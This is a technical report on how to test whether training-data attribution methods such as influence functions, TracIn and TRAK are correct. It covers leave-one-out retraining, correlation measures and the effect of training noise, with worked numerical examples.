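# How to test whether a training-data attribution method is correct

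## What an attribution score claims, and what would make it correct

Training-data attribution (TDA) explains a machine-learning model's behavior in terms of the data it was trained on. For a given output, such as the label the model gives a photograph, a TDA method assigns every training example an attribution score, a number that represents the example's effect on the output or its relevance to it. The highest-scoring examples serve as an explanation of the output, called an instance-based explanation. Engineers also use the scores to find faulty training data and to decide what to train on.

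An early case shows why such explanations need checking. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) trained an image classifier to tell dogs from fish, using 900 training images of each. The classifier correctly labelled a test image as a fish, and they displayed three training images that had helped it do so. Two had the highest scores of all, and suggested that the network had picked up the distinctive features of clownfish. The third was a dog. It isn't obvious from looking at these images whether they are the right three.

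Looking at the top-ranked training images does not show whether the attribution is correct. A training image can resemble a test image of a fish without having affected how the model classifies it, and an image of a dog may have mattered a good deal. In a two-class linear classifier, a dog whose features point away from those of the fish moves the weights in the same direction as another fish would. Which training images matter also depends on the model. Koh and Liang trained a second classifier, a support vector machine working on raw pixels, which labelled the same test image correctly. Its two top-ranked training images were different, and apparently resembled the test image only superficially.

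### The influence function

The scores start from the loss, a number that grows as the model's output for one example gets worse. For a classifier, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability given to the label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. For the test example's label, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, use the one the model predicted, because they want to explain the prediction. Other work uses the true label, and the two choices can give quite different scores for a misclassified image.

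The gradient of the loss, g, has one entry per model weight, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. The Hessian, H, is the square matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it measures how sharply that loss curves in each direction around the trained weights.

Koh and Liang wanted to know how the loss on a test example t would change if a training example z had never been in the data. Retraining without z gives the answer, the leave-one-out (LOO) effect, at the price of one training run per example. The influence function estimates it from the finished model:

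- Give z a little extra weight ε in the average training loss. The model weights that minimise this new average differ from the old ones by about −ε H⁻¹g(z).
- Removing z from a set of N examples is the same as setting ε = −1/N, so the weights shift by about (1/N) H⁻¹g(z).
- Multiply that shift by the test gradient to get the change in the loss on t.

influence(z, t) = (1/N) · g(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

A score of 0.002 is therefore a prediction: retrain without z, and the loss on t will be 0.002 higher. It can be wrong.

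The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum of the loss and that the loss curves upward in every direction there. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that neural networks usually violate both assumptions. Training rarely runs to convergence, and the loss is often flat or curves downward in some directions, which makes the inverse of H unstable or undefined. The usual fix is damping, or adding a constant λ to each diagonal entry of H before inverting it. Koh and Liang used λ = 0.01 for a small convolutional network that had not converged. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy is sensitive to λ, and that λ is hard to tune without a clear ground truth.

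A toy model with two weights shows that the inverse Hessian and damping can each change the sign of a score. The training gradient is (2, 1), the test gradient is (1, −1), and H is diagonal with entries 4 and 0.5. The scores here omit the factor 1/N, which does not affect signs or rankings. The plain dot product is 2 − 1 = 1, so z looks helpful. The inverse Hessian divides the first component by four and doubles the second, which gives 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, so z now looks harmful. Damping of λ = 10 changes the score to about +0.05. The sign changes at λ = 3, and for very large λ the training examples are ranked as they would be by the plain dot product.

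Koh and Liang found something similar on real data when they trained a logistic regression to separate handwritten 1s from 7s and computed scores for a test image of a 7. Without the inverse Hessian, every training 7 came out as helpful and every 1 as harmful, but many of the harmful training images were in fact 7s.

A trained model also depends on the seed, the number that fixes the random choices of a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Training on the same data with two seeds gives two different models, and Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) observe in *TRAK* that the training data cannot, by definition, explain the difference between them. A score can therefore refer to one trained model, or to the average of the models that the same data and procedure would produce. Deng, Hu and colleagues list limited floating-point precision as another cause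 of the variation, so fixing the seed does not always remove it.

### Methods that avoid or approximate the Hessian

The Hessian is also very large. One of the image classifiers that Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *dattri*, use as a benchmark has 4.83 million weights, which is small by current standards, and its full Hessian would have about 23 trillion entries. Several methods simply leave it out:

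Grad-Dot(z, t) = g(t) · g(z)

Grad-Cos(z, t) = g(t) · g(z) / (‖g(t)‖ ‖g(z)‖)

TracIn(z, t) = Σᵢ ηᵢ gᵢ(t) · gᵢ(z)

The formula uses a dot product because one small training step of size η on z lowers the loss on t by about η g(t) · g(z). *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, which adds up such terms over the course of training. In its ideal form, TracIn sums the actual fall in the loss on t at every step that used z, so the scores of all training examples add up exactly to the total fall. The practical form in the formula uses only saved checkpoints i, with step sizes ηᵢ, and assumes that training visits each example once between checkpoints.

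Grad-Dot is TracIn computed at only the last checkpoint, except for the step size. Grad-Cos divides by the lengths of the gradients to correct a problem that *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) describes: some outlying training examples have very large gradients, which would otherwise inflate their scores. The resulting score no longer has the units of a change in loss, so it can be used to rank examples but not to measure how much any of them mattered.

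TracIn and the influence function also measure different things. TracIn attributes the change in test loss between the start and end of training to individual training examples, while the influence function estimates what would happen if one example were removed. Suppose the training set holds two copies of the same useful image. Deleting either one changes almost nothing, so both LOO effects are near zero, yet both copies may have lowered the test loss during training and have high TracIn scores. Neither result is wrong, but a test based on one of these quantities will penalise a method designed to measure the other.

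Four more methods come up repeatedly in the tests:

- Representer points express the last layer's output, before its conversion to probabilities, as a weighted sum over training examples, and take each example's term as its score.
- TRAK approximates the network by a linear model, compresses the gradients with a random projection, applies a known formula for logistic regression, and combines the results from several models trained on random subsets of the data.
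- EK-FAC keeps the influence formula but approximates the Hessian layer by layer, using pairs of small matrices with a correction to their eigenvalues.
- SOURCE, as Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, describe it, divides training into a few segments, treats the gradients and the curvature as constant within each, and approximately differentiates through the whole run.

Papers use different sign conventions. Koh and Liang define influence as the effect of giving z more weight, so their formula has a minus sign in front and their positive scores mark harmful examples. Garima and colleagues give positive scores to examples that reduce the loss, and call them proponents. *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima* (2025) warns that the same training example can come out positive in one paper and negative in another for this reason alone. Representer points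 explain the model's output rather than its loss, and their signs reverse for test examples that the model misclassifies. In the formulas above and the rest of this report, a positive score means that removing the training example would raise the loss on the test example.

### Three meanings of "correct"

Suppose the dog in Koh and Liang's explanation has a high score. That score could be right in at least three ways.

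An attribution score could predict what retraining would do. For example, it could predict that the classifier would be less sure the test image is a fish if it were retrained without the dog image. This is the form of faithfulness that matters most for TDA, and Park and colleagues base their whole evaluation on it. They consider a method useful insofar as it predicts how the model's output changes when the training set changes. Hanawa and colleagues use "faithfulness" more broadly, for any explanation that reflects the model's underlying inference process. Retraining is one way to measure faithfulness in this broader sense.

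The explanation could also be plausible, meaning that it convinces the person reading it. Hanawa and colleagues consider explanations of the form "this is a cat because similar images were also cats", which look wrong if the similar image is a dog. They cite evidence that people tend to ignore an algorithm once they see it make errors, and argue that users given such an explanation may stop trusting a model whose predictions are fine. That loss of trust matters, but it doesn't show whether the dog image affected the prediction. Plausibility is also confused with correctness in feature attribution, which explains a prediction by parts of the input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that a method can match human annotations perfectly while the model relies on something outside the annotated region.

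Scores could also be judged by whether they help with a task, such as finding mislabelled examples for a person to correct. This usefulness is easy to measure and is often what an engineer cares about, but it depends on the task. Park and colleagues worry that such measures are too sensitive to the details of the task to support comparisons across settings. Success at the task also may not reflect good attribution, since Garima and colleagues note that methods that make no use of influence can find mislabelled examples too.

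A single method can do well on one of the three and fail on another. Grad-Cos did best in Hanawa and colleagues' plausibility tests, but it cannot be used in the usual search for mislabelled data. That search ranks training examples by self-influence, the score of an example for its own loss. Because the cosine of a gradient with itself is always 1, Grad-Cos gives every example the same self-influence, whether its label is right or wrong.

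| Test | Reference for the scores | Meaning of "correct" |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | Change in loss after retraining without one example | Faithfulness |
| Proximal Bregman response | Change in loss when the model moves away from one example but stays close to its trained state | Faithfulness, to a different question from retraining |
| Linear datamodeling score | Outputs of models retrained on random subsets | Faithfulness, for groups of examples |
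| Removal of top-ranked examples | Change in output after retraining without them | Faithfulness, for the top of the ranking |
| Mislabelled examples | Labels known to be wrong | Usefulness |
| Planted examples and known facts | Examples known to carry the behaviour | Faithfulness, if the model really learned it from them |
| Model randomisation | Ranking from a model with random weights | A minimum condition for faithfulness |
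| Identical class | Label predicted for the test example | Plausibility |

A planted example can contain a fact without being the reason the model knows it. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore train a second model without the relevant examples and check that the behaviour disappears before they test whether the scores find those examples. *From Behavior to Provenance* (Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues, 2026) tested separately whether methods find relevant data and whether they find data the model depends on, and a different method did best on each test. TracIn's top-ranked training tasks contained more of the relevant kind of data, but removing the tasks that an influence function ranked highest did more damage to the model.

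### Pearson and Spearman correlation

Many of these tests end with two lists of numbers, the scores a and the reference values b, and report how well they agree as a correlation. Pearson's r measures how close the pairs lie to a straight line:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √( Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(bᵢ − b̄)² )

Here ā and b̄ are the averages of the two lists. Spearman's ρ is the same calculation after replacing each number with its rank in its list, so only the order counts. Both coefficients range from −1, for perfect disagreement, to 1, for perfect agreement.

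Pearson's r and Spearman's ρ can differ greatly on the same data. Suppose the true effects of five training examples are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 50, in thousandths of a unit of loss, and a method scores them 4, 3, 2, 1 and 50. Pearson's r is 0.99, because the one large effect dominates the sum. Spearman's ρ is 0, because the other four are in reverse order. The method works for finding the most important training example but is useless for ranking the whole training set.

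By convention, leave-one-out (LOO) tests report Pearson correlation and the linear datamodeling score uses Spearman correlation, so their results are not directly comparable. The choice of correlation does not always matter much. When Quirke and colleagues computed both for four methods on a fine-tuned language model, the two correlations never differed by more than 0.05 and ranked the methods in the same order.

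Neither correlation measures whether predicted effects are the right size. A method that predicts every effect to be ten times its true size still scores a perfect 1 on both. Koh and Liang found an error of this general kind with a linear support vector machine, where the influence function considerably overestimated the changes in loss. They saw this because they plotted predicted against actual changes, and a correlation alone could have hidden it.

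## Retraining without one example

The most direct way to check an influence score is to retrain the model without the training example and measure the leave-one-out (LOO) effect itself. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) traces the idea to the statisticians Cook and Weisberg, who called it case deletion diagnostics in 1982. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) distinguishes the LOO effect, which is how one training example changes the model's behaviour on other data, from leave-one-out cross-validation, which measures the error on each held-out example to estimate how well a model generalises.

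### The protocol

1. Train a model on all N training examples and record its loss on the test example t.
2. Delete one training example z and train again with the same settings.
3. Subtract the first loss from the second. The difference is the LOO effect of z on t.
4. Put z back and repeat with other training examples.
5. Correlate the LOO effects with the attribution scores.

Retraining with the same settings takes care, because the two models would otherwise differ for reasons unrelated to the missing example. *LoRIF* (2026), which introduces a compressed form of the influence function, includes a LOO test on GPT2-small, a language model with 124 million weights. Each retrained model had the same initial weights as the full-data model and saw the training text in the same order. The experimenters did not replace the deleted passage, so its batch shrank from eight passages to seven and later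 batches stayed the same. They also switched off dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training.

### A worked example

Suppose a model is a single number, fitted to the data 2, 4 and 9 by minimising the average squared error. The best fit is the mean, 5. For a test value of 8, the loss is (8 − 5)² = 9.

| Deleted value | New mean | New test loss | LOO effect | Influence score |
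|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 25 | +16 | +8 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 2.25 | −6.75 | −6 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 6.25 | −2.75 | −2 |

The influence scores come from the formula in the previous section. The gradient of the squared error at 5 is 2(5 − x), which gives −6 for the test value and −8 for the training value 9. The second derivative is 2. The score for 9 is therefore (1/3) · (−6) · (1/2) · (−8) = 8.

Spearman's ρ between the last two columns is 1 and Pearson's r is about 0.99. The method therefore passes the test almost perfectly, even though its prediction for the largest effect is only half the actual value.

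The error arises because the influence function treats the deletion as a tiny change in weight, when it actually removes a third of the data. The function predicts that the mean will fall by 1.33 when 9 is deleted, but it falls by 2. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu et al., 2024) points out that this happens throughout linear regression, where the true shift equals the predicted shift divided by 1 − h. Here h is the example's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the example pulls the fitted line towards itself. For a mean of N examples, each has leverage 1/N, which is 1/3 in this case, so all three predicted shifts are too small by a factor of 1.5.

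The influence function also approximates the test loss with a straight line, although the squared error curves upward. With the correct shift, the straight line would give 12 for deleting 9, and the curvature adds the other 4. For 2 and 4, the error in the shift and the error from the straight line partly cancel, so those scores look much better.

In the toy example all three values have the same leverage, so the ranking is still correct. In most regressions leverage varies. Hu and colleagues show a small dataset in which the influence function gives one point the highest score, but deleting the point with the highest leverage changes the prediction more. They warn that scores can correlate well with the true effects and still be misleading for extreme examples, which are the ones an instance-based explanation shows to the user.

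### Koh and Liang's validation

Koh and Liang ran the test on a logistic regression model trained on 55,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They picked one test image that the model had misclassified and computed the influence of every training image on the loss for that image. Then they took the 500 training images with the largest influence, positive or negative, and retrained the model without each one in turn. The predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual changes in both size and order.

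Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights is the easy case, because its loss has a single minimum and training can reach it. The result confirms that the formula works where its assumptions hold. Koh and Liang then relaxed the assumptions. They had overestimated the effects for a linear support vector machine, whose loss has a sharp corner where the second derivative isn't informative. When they smoothed the corner to compute the scores but retrained with the original loss, the Pearson correlation over the 100 highest-scoring training images was 0.95.

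Koh and Liang's one deep network was a convolutional network with 2,616 weights, trained on a tenth of MNIST. The correlation was 0.86, again over the 100 highest-scoring images. This time, though, after an original run of 500,000 steps, they deleted an image and trained for 30,000 more steps from the learned weights instead of retraining from scratch. This saves a lot of computation, but it also makes the test easier to pass. The new model will probably stay near the original weights, where a local approximation is most likely to be right, while a model trained from scratch could end up with very different weights.

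### Deeper networks and larger datasets

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested how far the result extends beyond a tiny network with 2,616 weights. They began with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, each described by four measurements. Networks for this task are small enough that they could compute the Hessian exactly, so a crude approximation of its inverse could not explain any disagreement between the influence scores and retraining. They used the test flower with the highest loss and the top-scoring sixth of the training flowers, and retrained from the learned weights, as Koh and Liang had.

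A network with one hidden layer reached a Spearman correlation of 0.97 when trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.51 without it. Widening the hidden layer from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers lowered it too. In the deeper networks, the loss curved more sharply around the trained weights, and the predicted sizes of the weight changes matched the actual sizes less closely. Basu and colleagues attribute the low correlations partly to this curvature.

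They then tested image classifiers trained on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For each network, they took the 40 top-scoring training images and, leaving out one at a time, continued training for 6% of the original number of steps. The table gives the Spearman correlations for the test image with the highest loss, with the networks listed roughly from shallowest to deepest.

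| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, none | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

With weight decay, the correlation falls as the networks get deeper. The benefit of weight decay is less consistent, since three of the five networks on CIFAR-10 did better without it. Small differences in the table mean little because each correlation comes from only 40 pairs. With that many pairs, two unrelated lists of numbers give a correlation beyond ±0.31 about one time in twenty, so several of these values are compatible with no agreement.

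The correlation also depended on the test image. For LeNet on MNIST with weight decay, Pearson's r was 0.83 for the test image with the highest loss and 0.28 for one with a median loss. This is likely because a confident, correct prediction has a small loss gradient, so every training image has a small effect on it, and small effects are harder to rank.

At the largest scale, the scores and the LOO effects hardly agreed. Basu and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on the 1.2 million training images in ImageNet and used 50 deletions for each of two randomly chosen test images. All the correlations were below 0.15. They also continued training on the complete data for two epochs (passes through the data), as long as they had retrained after each deletion. With nothing deleted, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. Deleting one image in 1.2 million could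 easily have a smaller effect than these changes. They doubted that LOO retraining gives a reliable reference value at this scale, so the low correlations on ImageNet are weak evidence about the influence function's accuracy.

### The reply: is it the method or the test?

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size and found no statistically significant effect of depth or width on the correlation. They attributed the disagreement with the earlier work to its lack of repeats and statistical tests.

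This weakens the claim about depth and width on Iris but does not refute it. A non-significant result can also mean that the correlations varied too much between repeats for an effect to show. The experiments also differed, because Epifano and colleagues retrained only the last layer of the network and deleted the 40 training flowers with the highest loss, whereas Basu and colleagues deleted those with the highest influence. The two groups agree on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Epifano and colleagues found a significant correlation only for a small network on MNIST, and the correlation fell sharply for larger networks.

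What they dispute is the cause, and they blame the test on three counts:

- **The correlation.** They show two plots of predicted and actual effects that both have a Spearman correlation of about 0.85. In one, the values match closely apart from their scale, and in the other they differ widely.
- **The retraining.** On Iris, the test loss settled smoothly as training continued after a deletion. On MNIST it jumped sharply, which suggests that the model had left the minimum around which the influence function makes its approximation. Basu and colleagues had compared continued training with training from scratch and found similar correlations, but Epifano and colleagues object that nobody has shown this for large datasets.
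- **The size of the effect.** One example carries 1/150 of the weight in the average loss on Iris and about 1/60,000 on MNIST. The effect of a deletion shrinks accordingly, while the other sources of variation do not.

They conclude that low correlations are not evidence that influence-function explanations are wrong. That seems right for ImageNet, but it does little to support the method, because the test then can't confirm that the explanations are right either, and the only good results on neural networks so far came from very small networks.

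A cleaner experiment avoids continued training. For *dattri*, Deng and colleagues took 5,000 MNIST images and trained 5,000 logistic regressions, each without a different image, then did the same with a three-layer network of 110,000 weights. On logistic regression, every method they tested did better than chance, and most versions of the influence function did very well. On the three-layer network, none of the methods worked, including TracIn and TRAK, which rest on different approximations. When methods this different all fail, the reference value may be the problem. Deng and colleagues say the result fits a common view that the LOO test is less informative for such networks. They had only one retrained model per deletion, and an example's LOO effect can vary with the random seed.

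*LoRIF*'s test on GPT2-small suggests that model size alone is not the obstacle. GPT2-small is about a thousand times larger than the three-layer network on which every method failed. *LoRIF* averaged both the effects and the scores over 50 seeds, and obtained mean Spearman correlations of 0.40 for its own method and 0.36 for LoGRA, an earlier method whose compression it builds on. But each training run lasted only 384 steps, which may have given the models less time to diverge.

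### Cost, and the choice of examples

A complete test needs N + 1 training runs. If training is noisy, each deletion also needs repeated runs. According to the survey, the number of repeats grows with the inverse square of the acceptable error, so halving the error takes four times as many runs. Sindlinger and colleagues call the full procedure infeasible for large language models. *LoRIF*'s test took 2,550 runs to cover 50 deletions from a training set of 1,024 passages.

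The computation required depends on the number of deletions and hardly at all on the number of test examples. Once the retrained models exist, checking another test example only requires computing its loss under each of them. But Koh and Liang, and Basu and colleagues, deleted the highest-scoring training images, which differ from one test image to the next, so every new test image needed its own set of retrained models. This is why Koh and Liang plotted results for single test images and Basu and colleagues mostly used two per network. *LoRIF* chose its 50 deletions at random before computing any scores, so it could use the same models for 487 test passages. Basu and colleagues also ran one check with eight test images, and the contrast between networks held. Pearson's r was 0.91 for the small convolutional network on MNIST and 0.15 for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100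 classes.

Deleting only high-scoring examples also makes the test easier to pass. Suppose 200 training images strongly affect a prediction, and a method ranks 100 of them correctly but gives the other 100 a score of zero. If the experimenters delete only the 100 top-scoring images, the correlation is perfect because they never retrain without the images the method missed.

Basu and colleagues measured how much the choice matters. On the small convolutional network with weight decay, the scores agreed well with retraining for the 100 top-scoring images. For 100 images around the 30th percentile of the scores, the correlation dropped considerably. Part of that drop may come from the test rather than the method. Images in the middle of the ranking have similar, small effects, so a little noise can scramble their order. A random sample of deletions avoids favouring the method, but it will consist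 mostly of such images and may contain none of the few that matter most. Reporting results for top-scoring and random deletions separately would at least show which part of the ranking a user can rely on.

Even when the deleted examples are chosen at random, published intervals can leave out some of the uncertainty. *LoRIF* reports a 95% interval of 0.38 to 0.41 for its own method and 0.35 to 0.38 for LoGRA. These intervals come from resampling the test passages while keeping the same 50 deleted passages, and a different 50 could change both results.

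### Redundant examples

The problems so far are practical, and enough computing power would solve most of them. Redundancy would remain a problem even if computing power were unlimited and retraining had no noise.

Suppose a classifier gives each test image the label of the most similar training image. For one test image, the two most similar training images are identical copies of a photograph of a fish, and the next is a photograph of a dog. The prediction stays "fish" if one copy is deleted, but changes to "dog" if both are. As with the duplicated image in the comparison with TracIn, neither copy has an LOO effect, although here the two together decide the prediction. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) makes a related point that even a training example identical to the test example may have little LOO effect if removing it doesn't move the decision boundary.

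The same thing happens less abruptly in models that average over their data. A mean fitted to 2, 9 and 9 predicts 6.67. Removing one 9 lowers the prediction by 1.17, and removing both lowers it by 4.67, four times as much. Hu and colleagues prove the general rule for linear regression. If the data contain c copies of an example with leverage h, deleting all of them changes the prediction by c(1 − h)/(1 − ch) times as much as deleting one. In the example above, c is 2 and h is 1/3, which gives 4. The ratio always exceeds c and has no upper limit, so a group of examples can be decisive even when each member looks negligible. The influence function estimates a group's effect by adding its members' scores, so it predicts a fall of only 1.56 when both 9s are removed.

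The effects of deleting different examples can also cancel. *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (2022) ranked training examples by their actual LOO effects and then deleted them in that order. On average, deleting the top two changed the test loss less than deleting the top one alone. Deleting one example can change the structure of the trees, and the second example's LOO effect was measured with the first still in the training set. Recomputing the effects after each deletion helped, but two approximate methods that ranked examples less accurately for single deletions overtook it as more examples were deleted.

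A high LOO correlation supports claims about deleting one example, but claims about deleting several need separate evidence. Many uses of attribution involve several, such as removing every document that taught a model some behaviour. Quirke and colleagues state that the methods in their library assume the effect of removing a set is roughly the sum of its members' LOO effects. This assumption fails when data are redundant, and real training sets contain many near-copies. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that redundancy lowers the performance of attribution methods for language models, based on a benchmark that varies one property of the training text at a time.

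Basu and colleagues suggested deleting groups of images from large datasets like ImageNet, because a group's effect should be easier to distinguish from noise. But larger deletions depart further from the small changes that the influence function assumes. In Basu and colleagues' preliminary trials with groups of different sizes, the correlations for a ResNet-18 on MNIST ranged from 0.01 to 0.21.

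## When retraining disagrees with itself

The LOO test uses the change in loss after retraining as the ground truth. But two people who run it with different random seeds will measure different changes because of training noise, the variation between models trained on the same data. On some networks, their results are almost unrelated.

### Noise on both sides of the comparison

Suppose the loss on a test image varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05, and removing one training image raises this loss by 0.001 on average. If we train one model with the image and one without it, using different seeds, the difference between their losses has a standard deviation of about 0.07, which is seventy times the effect. Averaging over more pairs of models reduces this noise, but it would take 20,000 pairs to bring the standard error down to 0.0005, half the size of the effect.

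Numbers like these are realistic for large datasets, where one deletion has a tiny effect. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, split the error of any prediction p about a retrained model's output f into two parts:

average of (p − f)² = (p − average of f)² + variance of f

A better attribution method can reduce only the first term. The variance of f is the same for every method, because it does not come from the data.

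The attribution scores are noisy too. A method computes them from a trained model, so a different seed gives different gradients and a different Hessian. Some methods add randomness of their own, such as the random projection in TRAK. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, work out how much each kind of noise lowers a correlation. Let λ be the variance of the noise in the retrained outputs divided by the variance of the real effects, and let c be the same ratio for the scores. With R retraining runs per deletion and E sets of scores to average, their formulas combine to give

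observed correlation = true correlation / √((1 + λ/R)(1 + c/E))

Vary and colleagues estimated λ for models retrained on random subsets of the data. It was 3.43 for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and 0.19 for BERT, an older language model, on a question-answering task. When λ is 3.43 and each subset gets one run, a perfect method would score only 0.48. They also show how to correct subset scores for this effect.

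λ should be far larger for single deletions than for random halves, because removing one example changes a model much less than removing half the data. If the effects of individual examples simply add up, the variance of their total across random halves of N examples is about N/4 times the variance of the individual effects across single deletions. With 50,000 training images, a λ of 3.43 for random halves would become about 43,000 for single deletions, and a perfect method would score about 0.005.

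### LOO effects from two seeds

In *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, Karthikeyan K and Anders Søgaard measured how well LOO effects agree across seeds. They trained small convolutional networks to tell 0 from 1 in MNIST, using 1,000 training images, and A from B in CoMNIST, a set of handwritten letters, using about 800. Both tasks were easy, and the networks classified at least 95% of the images correctly.

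They trained models from four sets of starting weights and kept everything else fixed. For each of 200 test images, they scored every training image under each of the four, and correlated the scores for all six pairs. They then trained two separate groups of 20 models, varying the data order as well as the starting weights. They averaged the scores within each group and correlated the two averages. The table gives the mean Pearson correlations.

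| Scores | MNIST, single models | CoMNIST, single models | MNIST, averages of 20 | CoMNIST, averages of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOO effect | 0.043 | 0.008 | 0.595 | 0.007 |
| Influence function | 0.023 | 0.000 | 0.005 | −0.011 |
| TracIn | 0.782 | 0.791 | 0.939 | 0.944 |
| Representer points | 0.862 | 0.628 | 0.995 | 0.943 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.782 | 0.617 | 0.960 | 0.865 |
| Grad-Cos | 0.955 | 0.963 | 0.996 | 1.000 |

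Each retrained model started from the same initial weights as the full-data model it was compared with, but the LOO effects still depended almost entirely on which weights those were. The effects were not much more consistent when only the data order or only the batch size changed, with LOO correlations of at most 0.15.

These figures limit what any method can score. Under the noise formula, two independent measurements of the same effects correlate at 1/(1 + λ/R), which is the square of a perfect method's score. So if single-run LOO effects correlate with each other at 0.043, a method that predicted every average effect exactly would score only about 0.21 against one run. On CoMNIST it would score about 0.09.

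When an explanation shows only the top-ranked images, the overlap between the top tenths of two rankings is more informative. For LOO effects, this overlap was 19% on MNIST and 12% on CoMNIST, compared with 10% by chance. For Grad-Cos it was 55% and 35%, which is surprisingly low given correlations above 0.95. One possible explanation is that Grad-Cos scores mainly separate the two classes, and that the seed barely affects this separation but does affect the order within each class.

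Averaging over 20 models made most methods more consistent. For LOO effects on MNIST, it raised the correlation to 0.595, from 0.238 for single models that differed in both starting weights and data order. But the Spearman correlation reached only 0.130, so the agreement probably comes from a few images with large effects. On CoMNIST, the LOO correlation stayed near zero. The correlation between single models was 0.004, and if that correlation is real, each group would need about 2,200 models to reach 0.9. Averaging didn't make the influence function more consistent either. K and Søgaard used the exact inverse Hessian and found that small changes in damping altered the scores a lot.

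They conclude that LOO retraining is not a gold standard for neural networks, and prefer to test methods on planted examples. Part of their argument is that removing an example changes every later state of the model, so the final change in loss is not caused by that example alone. This seems too strong, because someone who wants to know what retraining would do wants those knock-on effects included. The experiments do show that one run, or even 20, can be a very poor measurement of the average effect.

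### Is there an effect to find?

A low overall correlation could hide some pairs of images with a dependable effect. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, looked for them by treating each LOO effect as a random variable, with a mean and a spread over possible training runs. For a training image z and a test image t, their procedure is:

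1. Train on the full data with ten seeds, and save the model after each of the last five epochs. This gives 50 models.
2. Do the same with z left out.
3. Subtract the loss on t under every full-data model from the loss on t under every model trained without z. This gives 2,500 differences.
4. Run a t-test of whether the true mean difference is zero, with t = mean / √(variance / 2,500).

The test produces a p-value, the probability of observing a mean at least this far from zero if the true mean were zero. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as evidence of an effect.

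Nguyen and colleagues did this for every pair of images in two small datasets. MNIST3 has 150 training and 900 test images from three of the MNIST digit classes, and the other dataset has 500 training and 500 test images from CIFAR-10. They used a network with two convolutional layers, and applied the same test to attribution scores from the same models. The table gives the mean p-values.

| Data | What varies | LOO effect | Influence function | Grad-Dot | Grad-Cos |
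|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST3 | Starting weights | 0.331 | 0.352 | 0.363 | 0.003 |
| MNIST3 | Batches only | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Starting weights | 0.692 | 0.575 | 0.587 | 0.356 |
| CIFAR-10 | Batches only | 0.487 | 0.484 | 0.517 | 0.236 |

With random starting weights, the average pair on either dataset shows no clear effect. Fixing the starting weights and varying only the batches makes most effects consistent on MNIST3 but not on CIFAR-10.

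These p-values are better for comparing settings than for judging a single pair. If no training image had any effect, a correct test would give p-values averaging 0.5, so a mean of 0.692 is a sign of poor calibration. The 2,500 differences come from only 50 models on each side, and five of those share a training run, so dividing by 2,500 makes effects look too certain. But the test also subtracts losses across different seeds, which makes effects look less certain because it counts a lot of variation as noise that would cancel within a seed. The high p-values on CIFAR-10 suggest that mixing seeds is the larger problem there.

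Nguyen and colleagues also report that noise grows with model complexity. On MNIST3, the mean p-value for the LOO effect was 0.025 for two convolutional layers, 0.370 for three and 0.786 for a vision transformer, a larger pretrained network in which they trained only small added layers. On CIFAR-10, the values were 0.623, 0.687 and 0.777. The figure for the two-layer network is different here because it leaves out the extra checkpoints.

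The evidence for the third layer is weaker than it looks. In the main text, all these results come from varying the batches, but in the appendix, those for the three-layer network come from varying the starting weights. If the appendix is right, the fair comparison is 0.331 with 0.370 on MNIST3 and 0.692 with 0.687 on CIFAR-10, which is hardly a rise. The transformer had about as many trainable weights as the three-layer network, so the number of weights does not explain the transformer's noisier results. A pretrained model may depend less on any one of 150 new images.

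The two-layer network also had a high mean p-value, 0.761, when trained on all 60,000 MNIST images, in a check of 1,000 pairs.

Finally, Nguyen and colleagues averaged each method's scores over the 50 models and found that no method's averages tracked the average LOO effects. The scores did track the change in loss after one more training step on the example, which changes the model much less than retraining from scratch does.

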